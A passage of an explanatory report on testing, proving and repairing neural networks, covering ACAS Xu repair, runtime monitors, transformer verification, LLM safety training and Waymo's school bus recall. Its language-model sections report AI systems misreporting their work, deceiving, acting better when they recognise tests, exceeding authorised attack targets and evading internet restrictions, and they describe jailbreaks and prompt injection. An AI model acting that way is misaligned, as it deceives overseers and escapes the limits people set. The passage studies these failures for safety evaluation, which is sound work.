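Dong and colleagues construct such gates automatically. Their program tries to prove the property on the whole region and halves the region when the proof fails. When it cannot usefully divide a part further, it makes a copy of the network for that part and finds the neurons with the most influence on the violation. It sets the outputs of a few of these neurons to constants until the verifier proves the property there. In use, a gate checks which part an input belongs to and sends it to the right copy. All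 other inputs go to the original network.

The evaluation covered 36 cases in which an ACAS Xu network violates a property. The program corrected 98.46% of the faulty parts on average and fixed the outputs of about three neurons in each. For N2,9 and property 8, it corrected all 11 parts, whereas the decoupled repair covered only ten two-dimensional slices. The corrected networks gave the same answer as the originals on 97.51% of the sampled inputs for which the original answer was already allowed. The system can raise an alarm when an input falls into a part that the program could not correct, but somebody then has to decide what to do.

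The gates are essential to this method. When Dong and colleagues ran the altered copies of their largest CIFAR-10 classifier on all test images without gates, the copies kept only about 60% of the original accuracy. A gate needs a fast, exact test of whether an input belongs to a region, so a gate for a condition such as fog is as hard to build as any other restriction on a network's use.

Engineers can also correct a network at runtime by having a simple controller they trust take over when the network's choice would be dangerous. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If it brakes immediately, it needs 40 metres to stop. But if the network chooses an action every half second and can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, its next choice could bring the car 10.25 metres closer and raise its speed to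 21 metres per second. The car would then need another 44.1 metres to stop. A monitor should therefore hand control to the simple controller, which brakes, when the obstacle is less than 54.35 metres away.

This works without any proof about the network, which may have billions of parameters or be impossible to verify. The proof covers the monitor, the brakes and the switch between them. It assumes that the sensors are accurate, that the figure for braking performance is correct, and that a safe action exists. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and doing nothing may be unsafe for ACAS Xu because two aircraft may already be on a collision course. A cautious monitor may also take over so often that the network is of little use.

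### What finds, what proves and what changes

These methods combine activities that the definitions keep apart, so they are a good test of the definitions.

| Method | What finds failures | What proves the property | What changes the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample-guided repair | a verifier, sometimes with a falsifier | the verifier's last run | the search for new parameters |
| Adversarial training | an attack such as PGD | nothing | the training steps |
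| Repair by linear programming | no search needed once the corners are known | the inequalities at the corners | the solution to the same inequalities |
| Certified training | bounds, sometimes with an attack | a verifier after training | the training steps |
| Runtime gates | a verifier | the verifier, part by part | the gates and altered copies |
| Fallback controller | a monitor, one decision at a time | a proof about the monitor and fallback | the switch to the fallback |

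Adversarial training is the easiest method to classify. PGD tests the current network, and the training step changes the network in response. This process does not prove that the final network is robust, no matter how many attacks fail against it.

Provable repair is a harder case, because a single linear program produces both the new weights and the reason to trust them. The two can still be separated, since someone given only the result a = 0.98, who knows nothing about the solver, can prove P1 by checking x = 0 and x = 1.

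When a property covers only a finite list of inputs, testing the network on every one of them can prove that the property holds. *WARP* (2026) describes a repair method of this kind for transformers that process text. The method approximates the effect of a weight change with a linear formula, solves for a small change, and recomputes the formula, repeating these steps until the network gives the right answers on the inputs being repaired. Other listed inputs must keep their original answers. Because the formula is only approximate, the final check runs the actual network on every listed input.

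Certified training computes bounds for the current weights and then changes those weights, so the certificate has to come from a calculation on the final weights. Each image counted in certified accuracy has a proof, but the claim that the network will do about as well on new images is statistical and depends on the test images being a fair sample.

CARE has a step called property verification, but Sun and colleagues count a safety property as satisfied when the share of inputs that violate it is below a chosen threshold. Under this report's definitions, that step is testing unless the threshold is zero and the check covers every input.

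Whether a runtime gate counts as repair depends on what "the network" refers to. The original weights don't change, so the weights file alone contains no repair. But the network together with its gates and copies computes a different function, and Dong and colleagues prove the property for that function. It makes sense to call this a repair of the combined system, as long as the certificate also refers to the combined system.

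A fallback controller does not repair the network in either sense, because the network still produces the same bad outputs. The monitor checks each output as it arrives, much as an oracle checks a test, except that the result takes effect immediately. If an engineer copies the network into another vehicle without the monitor, all the bad outputs will reach that vehicle's controls.

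## Large language models: much testing, little proof

A large language model is a trained network too. It takes in a text, split into words and parts of words called tokens, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

In principle, people can test, verify and repair a large language model like any other network, but nobody can write most of what they want from it as a property (X, Y). The set X would contain every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 prompts of exactly 100 tokens, a number with 470 digits. Nobody has an exact description of Y, which would have to define every honest or harmless answer. Developers therefore test these models heavily and retrain them when the results are bad, but they can prove very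 little about them.

### Evaluation and red-teaming

In an evaluation, testers run the model on a fixed set of prompts or tasks and measure how often it fails. In red-teaming, they search for prompts that make it fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model is working on. It also covers whether the model invents facts, obeys restrictions and stays honest when a search tool is broken. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran their own evaluations.

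A language model's output is harder to judge than a classifier's, because a good answer can take many forms. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used three kinds of scorer. The first applies a fixed rule, such as whether the answer matches an expected one. The second has another language model grade a free-form answer, and the third has one grade the transcript of a multi-step task. If the grading model makes mistakes, the measured failure rate is wrong too.

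New tests often follow an accident. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is authorised to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on the behaviour behind the accident, but if the test had consisted of, for example, 100 independent runs, the failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 3% under the rule of three.

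### Proofs about transformers

Almost all large language models are transformers, and their attention layers cause difficulties that ReLU networks do not. For each token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with the keys of the others to get scores, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Attention therefore multiplies two signals that depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network multiplies its signals only by fixed weights.

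Suppose a number q from a query and a number k from a key each lie between 0 and 1. Their product can't exceed either q or k, because neither number is above 1. If q = 0.2 and k = 0.9, the product is 0.18, so the bound q is nearly exact and the bound k is far too high. If the values are swapped, k is the better bound. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that the leading earlier method always uses the same one of the two bounds. The smaller bound equals q - ReLU(q - k), so a verifier can combine the two with its existing techniques for ReLUs.

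Liu and colleagues tried this on ten transformers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, among them TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. The property to be proved is that the label stays the same when the lists of numbers representing certain words each change by at most ε. Their bounds were tighter than the earlier method's on most of the 1,400 questions. A proof of this kind covers replacing a word with a synonym only if the synonym's numbers lie within ε of the original's. Liu and colleagues say the verification of transformers is at a very early stage.

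Work on larger models has so far dealt with their parts. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) bounds the output of one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 blocks of 12 heads. If the query and the keys can all vary within boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, a program can compute the worst case in polynomial time, which gives an exact value to compare the bounds with.

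This comparison matters because the user cannot tell a loose bound from a fragile model, as with claim Q, where interval arithmetic returned "unknown" for a property that held. Ataei proves that the excess of the new bound shrinks with the square of the permitted change, so halving the change cuts the excess to roughly a quarter, while the range of the output itself only halves. On GPT-2's heads, the bound was typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, two standard bound propagation methods. But limiting the output of one head falls far short of limiting the text that 144 heads and the layers between them produce.

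In 2026, proofs therefore seem to have reached no further than a narrow robustness property of a small classifier, or a numerical bound on one part of an old language model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks for another approach in formal language theory, which relates transformers to simpler machines whose abilities mathematicians understand well. This can show what an architecture is able to compute, but not by itself what a particular trained model will answer. A faster verifier would also still need someone to define the allowed answers.

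### Editing facts and unlearning

Repair can mean changing a single stored fact. Some editing methods treat a layer as a matrix W that turns a signal k, representing the question, into a signal Wk, representing the answer. To replace the answer with v*, the engineer adds

(v* - Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

to W. The new matrix turns k into exactly v*, so this is a point repair with a guarantee for that one signal. For any other signal k′, the output moves by the same correction multiplied by (k·k′)/(k·k).

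If k = (1, 0) and k′ = (0.8, 0.6), the output for k′ moves by 80% of the correction. This is useful if k′ comes from another wording of the same question, but harmful if it comes from a different fact. Practical editing methods shape the change to disturb common signals less, but they have no exact list of which answers should change. The damage can also extend far beyond neighbouring facts, as with the localised edits in *Human Interventions as Labels* that made models in two families collapse.

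Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to make weapons, but removal is hard to tell from suppression. Suppose an engineer multiplies the output of the two-neuron network by a new weight c and sets c to 0. The network now outputs 0 for every input, but a and b are unchanged, and setting c back to 1 restores every output. Similarly, researchers have found that a little further training, sometimes on unrelated text, can bring back answers that a language model had apparently forgotten. Testing whether the model gives those answers now therefore can't establish that the knowledge has been removed.

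### Further training against ten failures

Most repairs of language models consist of further training. Chen and colleagues used agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that would correct ten failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Each attempt trained a model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters for roughly half an hour on one graphics processor. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

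For each failure, the agents tried to improve the scores on three to five benchmarks. The measure of success on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

closed = (score - baseline) / (1 - baseline).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0. An ordinary average would give 60%.

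Each of the ten failures had one further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. Chen and colleagues then chose a method for each failure by its score on the hidden benchmark and tested it with Petri, a program that simulates conversations designed to bring out a model's bad behaviour. The repaired models did better for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

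This is good evidence that the repairs generalise, because neither the search nor the choice of method depended on the Petri results. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

However, the complete set-up closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap in two comparison runs on sycophancy, so most of the measured failure remained. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement survives extensive later training on other tasks.

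Their check for drawdown is also lenient. It rejects a method only if the model's score on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following falls so far that the new 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the old one. If each interval extends 3 points on either side of the score, a model could lose almost 6 points and the method would still pass.

Correcting one failure can worsen another. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and rejected any change that made one of them significantly worse. This resembles adding P2 as a second condition when repairing P1, except that tests are used to check whether the condition holds. After about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 training examples, the repaired model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Claude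 Opus 4.8.

### When the model recognises a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported an attempt to train models out of covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. The models learned to read a set of written principles, such as a ban on strategic deception, and to reason about them before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives these rates before and after the training:

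| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, OpenAI o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, OpenAI o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations resembling real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The first two rows cover 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built separately from the training tasks. The rates fell to about a thirtieth of their earlier level, but in conversations that resemble real use, deception fell by only about half. The two kinds of test use different methods, so their figures are not directly comparable, and OpenAI does not fully understand why the results differ. One possible cause is that the models could often tell they were being tested.

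A model can behave better in tests than in use because its output depends on its input, and artificial tests can contain details that real work lacks. If those details improve the model's behavior, the test inputs are not a representative sample of the inputs it will receive in use.

Suppose a model acts covertly in 1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and in 10% of all others, and that it classifies 20% of test tasks as tests. The measured rate of covert action is then 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%. If training changes only the share of test tasks that the model classifies as tests, from 20% to 95%, the measured rate drops to 1.45%, although the model still acts covertly in 10% of the real tasks it does not classify as tests.

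OpenAI has evidence that something like this contributed to its results. The models write out their reasoning before they act, and the researchers could edit that text. Removing remarks about being evaluated made covert actions more frequent, and inserting such remarks made them rarer. The training had also made the models more aware of being tested. The fall from 31.4% to 14.2% suggests that at least some of the repair carries over, but the 0.4% rate in the tests does not establish that the rate in use is equally low.

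OpenAI also warns that training against deception may remove it or may teach the model to hide it better, and the test results would look the same in both cases. Reading the model's reasoning can help tell the two cases apart, as long as that reasoning reflects what drives the model's actions.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

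The decision to shelve the model, rather than the tests, kept these faults away from users, but it also meant they did not get the better writing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off, because the company wants a model that respects its limits but keeps working when a task gets hard. The model was judged not to do this well enough, and no verifier could have checked that judgement.

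The case also shows that a test result for one version is weak evidence about the next. GPT-6 Astra had never gone beyond its target in the evaluation built after the Hugging Face break-in, but its successor fell short on staying within its authorisation.

OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The blogger thezvi quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most evaluations of this kind, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses, but this only partly corrected the jailbreak problem.

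Leaving out obstacles is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show how far OpenAI had corrected GPT-6.1's behaviour. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since evaluations become more misleading as models improve. The scores cannot establish that, but they are weaker evidence than the same scores would have been for an older model, because the newer model recognises tests more often.

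### What lower failure rates are worth

Repeated testing and training are good enough for many purposes. If the rates for o3 carried over to real use, the model would act covertly in 4 of every 1,000 tasks instead of 130. Even if the true reduction is only half, users are better off. The process is also becoming cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that running one of their agents costs about 4 dollars an hour, so a developer who finds a new failure can build a test for it and quickly try many repairs.

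This cycle resembles counterexample-guided repair, but it uses tests instead of a verifier, so it never ends with a proof. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated AI safety research could produce convincing results containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then trust an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues think their own task is less exposed to this danger because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a repair works. But they acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it seemed too minor in weaker models to justify one.

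A hidden benchmark can show that a repair for sycophancy works on unfamiliar questions about sycophancy, but because somebody chose it to measure sycophancy, it is unlikely to reveal a different failure that nobody had thought of. Without a specification, a developer can report how often the model failed each test, but not which failures the tests missed. This matters little to someone who uses the model to draft letters and checks them before sending, but it matters a great deal when an attacker can choose the prompts or when even one bad action by an agent would be unacceptable.

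Requirements about an agent's actions are sometimes easier to state than requirements about its text, and developers can enforce them outside the model. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company treated this as a separate matter from GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg reports that it resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. If the connection is really closed, an agent cannot reach an outside website, whatever tokens the model produces. The earlier restrictions were also meant to control what the agent could reach, but it found a loophole.

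## The three activities in safety-critical deployment

Engineers who use neural networks in driverless cars, aircraft or medical devices need tests, proofs and repairs, each at a different stage. These systems have to meet many requirements at once, and engineers can't isolate the networks from the world they act in. Cutting off a model's internet access, by contrast, works because the requirement is simple and engineers can enforce it outside the model.

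### From hazard to operation

*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2020) cites a development process whose six phases are setting requirements, selecting data, choosing the network's structure, training, testing, and customer acceptance. The process has no separate phase for proof, repair or monitoring.

The requirements come from hazards. For a driverless car, one hazard is hitting a child who is getting off a school bus, so the car must stay still while the bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. This rule is clear for the car, but it can't be stated exactly as a property of a network that reads camera images, because nobody can define the set of all pictures of such buses. Engineers can partly solve this by splitting the task between one component that reports whether a bus with active signals is present and another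 that decides whether to drive. The rule for the second component can be stated exactly, so a verifier may be able to prove that the component follows it, but the first component has to be tested on images.

Some properties can also come from the network itself. *SafeDNN*, a set of NASA slides by Pasareanu, describes a program that looks for rules such as "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network gives this answer". A verifier can then try to prove them. One rule found for ACAS Xu gives ranges of distance, angle and speed for which the advisory is "clear of conflict". But such a rule describes what the network does, and the network may be wrong, so an expert still has to compare the rule with the hazards.

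Tests then have to cover the system's operating conditions, such as its roads, weather and hours. Pasareanu also describes a method between testing and proof that computes how much of the input space leads to a given answer. An example of such a quantity is the 2% of P1's interval on which the original two-neuron network fails. On ACAS Xu, ordinary sampling gave similar results but missed some cases with a small, nonzero probability of a wrong answer.

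If the analysis finds a failure, engineers can repair the network, but they then have to analyse it again before release. Lu and colleagues give the example of a care robot that can reach its patient from everywhere except the kitchen. After a repair, it can reach the patient from the kitchen but drives unsafely in the patient's bedroom, where it used to be safe. Tests that start only in the kitchen would miss this new failure.

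Monitoring continues after release. It can reveal failures and show that the system is encountering conditions the tests left out. Zhang and Li point out that if the network keeps learning in use, the checks have to continue while it runs.

### What each result permits

| Result | What it permits next | What it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | a bound on the failure rate, if the tests were a random sample of real use | a claim that no failures exist |
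| Proven | use on the inputs the property covers, without a separate guard against violations | use on other inputs, or reliance on the proof after a change |
| Counterexample | repair, restricted use, or a decision not to release | a conclusion about how common the failure is |
| Unknown | more computing time, a smaller region, further tests or a runtime guard | treating the property as true or as false |
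| Failure in the field | containment, a search for the cause and for similar cases, and a new property if none applied | assuming that the network caused it, or that correcting one case corrects the others |

A failure in the field can send engineers back to the requirements. Suppose they deploy the two-neuron network after the repair that used a margin of 0.001 and set a = 0.979 and b = 0.975. Both properties hold, but neither covers inputs between 1 and 1.5. Over that range the output falls from -0.979 to -0.981, and the operator finds that any output below -0.979 damages the equipment.

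The obvious new property requires an output of at least -0.979 on [1, 1.5]. But P2, with its margin, requires an output of at most -0.981 at 1.5. No network can satisfy both, so further training or repair cannot fix the conflict. Someone has to decide which requirement to relax.

### What authorities and standards ask

In engineering standards, "verification" often means any check that a product meets its requirements, including tests. A manufacturer can therefore call a network verified without proving anything about it.

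IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, comes closest to requiring proof. According to Zhang and Li, it highly recommends formal methods for systems at its high safety levels. But the edition they reviewed did not recommend AI, so they considered the standard inapplicable to neural networks.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed rules on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. In the guidance, EASA asks for checks on the trained model and again on the version installed in the aircraft, since converting the model for the aircraft's hardware can alter its outputs. Formal methods can provide evidence for these checks but are not compulsory. Under the EU's general rules for aircraft design, a manufacturer classifies each change as minor or major, and a major change needs a new approval.

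SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint aviation standard, known as ARP6983 and ED-324. Its drafts focus on networks whose parameters stay fixed in use, and they treat designing a model, verifying it and building it into a product as separate activities. Following such a standard helps a manufacturer show compliance, but the aviation authority still decides what approval a later change needs.

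For cars, ISO 26262 requires a safety case, an argument supported by evidence that the safety requirements are complete and the vehicle meets them. ISO/PAS 8800 extended this approach to AI in December 2024. It covers verification and validation, safety analysis, and measures during operation separately, and does not generally require formal proof. After a change, the manufacturer is expected to check whether the safety argument still holds. The specification is voluntary. US manufacturers also certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, so they can usually release new driving software without asking the regulator first.

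The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain changes to an AI-based medical device in advance. Under its 2024 guidance, a predetermined change control plan should describe the planned modifications, how the maker will carry out and test them, and their benefits and risks. If an update passes the planned tests and stays within the plan, the maker can release it without a new marketing submission. Other changes follow the ordinary rules, which may require one. The guidance treats the modification and its tests separately but does not require a formal proof. This is a sensible way to avoid delaying useful repairs, but its safety depends on whether the planned tests would reveal a regression.

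The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release and monitor them in use. If a system does not comply, the provider has to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, the Act's check before release. Systems that keep learning do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one. The Act requires robustness but not a mathematical proof of it.

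These duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Cars and civil aircraft remain mostly under their own laws, so the Act's duties apply to them only indirectly.

### Waymo's school bus recall

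Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, released new driving software on 20 August 2025 and deployed it broadly in mid-September. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Waymo's system already had features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The August software changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterward, the system sometimes classified a car that was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

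The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports. In October, Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying an increase in such incidents. On 30 October, a company committee decided to correct it without waiting for the next regular release.

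Waymo installed the correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus, and it makes other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. Waymo told NHTSA that it had validated the correction, but the recall report does not describe the tests. Waymo decided to conduct a recall on 2 December, after it had updated the cars, and filed the report on 10 December.

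NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, asks for much more, with separate questions about tests, design changes and causes. It also asks how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a failure rate, and what role remote human assistants play.

Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the Austin school district had 19 violations on video between 19 August and 14 November. Because this number is higher, some cars appear to have passed buses for other reasons, and correcting this one fault might not prevent those violations.

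### Violations after the update

The district complained that five violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter assuring it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. These violations are weak evidence that the update failed, because the last of the district's 19 recorded violations was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing it. The cars involved may still have had the old software.

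Later incidents are harder to explain this way. In January 2026, CBS News reported at least four violations since the update (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*). Waymo had also tested two cars with seven school buses of different makes for four hours. Another two or three violations followed, according to School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

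*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the best-documented case. On 12 January, a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash, and the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

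The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off school buses, which would have kept the software out of these dangerous situations until the company had a reliable fix. Waymo refused. Speaking about the district's experience, Pickford complained in The Texas Tribune (2026) that the cars "were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket.

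On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the correction. But the January figures from Austin show 19 violations before the installation was finished and about four after it, so NHTSA must be counting later incidents or a different set of them.

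Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If its cars met 2,000 stopped school buses a week during 20 weeks of school, and every violation led to a citation, then having no citations in those 40,000 encounters would support a failure rate of at most about one in 13,000. But many buses may have no camera, so the absence of citations is weaker evidence than 40,000 passed tests would be. It is also compatible with NHTSA's finding, because later updates may have corrected what the November update missed.

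### How much of the fault lay in a neural network

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large trained model, part of which predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. Since the August change affected prediction, a neural network probably contributed to the fault. But the recall report does not mention a neural network, and it leaves the field for the cause blank. It describes a new prediction method that worked badly with an older rule about giving way.

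The correction may have changed a network's parameters, a rule that uses the network's output, or both. If Waymo changed only the rule, the network still makes the same predictions, and the correction repairs the driving system rather than the network. Engineers would then have to analyse that whole system again, because testing the prediction network alone would not show whether the car now stays where it is.

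The incident on 12 January had a different immediate cause, since the car drove on after a person gave it the wrong answer. The software still played a part, because it had to request an answer and then relied on it. Fixing the conflict between prediction and giving way would not have prevented this incident, although the result on the road was the same. An engineer who only counted violations could not tell whether the old fault had survived the update or the cars had a second one.

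Waymo's later recalls also involve more than object recognition. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that may slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drive into motorway construction zones because they prioritise avoiding other hazards, fail to recognise the zone, or both.

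### Proof before release or correction afterwards

Lu and colleagues argue that without a proof, a network may have undiscovered counterexamples that threaten lives. A driverless car could hit a pedestrian, or an insulin device could give an overdose. On this view, waiting for failures in use means testing the network on the public, and a regulator should want guarantees before release. The case is strongest when a single failure can kill many people or when failures are too rare to appear in any practical number of tests.

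Waymo's position relies on testing, monitoring and quick correction. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week and are safer around them than human drivers. The Austin district had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. The comparison with human drivers matters because removing the Waymo cars could put worse drivers in their place. But a fair comparison would use violations per encounter rather than total violations, since there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars.

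Correction can be fast. Waymo began installing its update six days after deciding to, and every affected car had it 12 days later. But 56 days passed between the first known incident and the end of the installation, and cars kept driving past school buses during that time. One update can improve a whole fleet, which is impossible with human drivers, but a fault in shared software also affects the whole fleet at once. None of the 83 studies that Zhang and Li reviewed focused on defending against failures with a common cause.

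Pasareanu names the lack of formal specifications and the size of networks as obstacles to proof. Full verification of Lu and colleagues' simulated vehicles took hundreds of hours of computing. Requiring proof for the whole driving system would probably keep every driverless car off the road, including those that are safer than the drivers they replace.

A narrower requirement is more realistic. In the fault that Waymo described, the car had usually begun to yield to the bus, so the system had recognised that it should stop. Engineers could require that the car never moves while the system's record shows a school bus with active signals, apart from listed exceptions such as an instruction from a police officer. They could try to prove that the part that makes the decision meets this requirement, or enforce it with a simple runtime guard. Either approach would have prevented the fault if the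 record was right, but not the incident on 12 January if the assistant's "No" went into the record.

Monitoring is better suited to failures that nobody specified, because a camera on a bus can record behaviour that no engineer thought to forbid, but it can detect a failure only after someone has been exposed to it. The school bus failure violated a requirement that was already specified. Texas law required drivers to stay stopped, and Waymo had programmed its cars to yield to school buses, but the checks before the August release did not prevent a change in prediction from breaking that behaviour. It is hard to justify waiting for reports from the road when the requirement is this clear and a test or a proof about the decision could have found the conflict before release.
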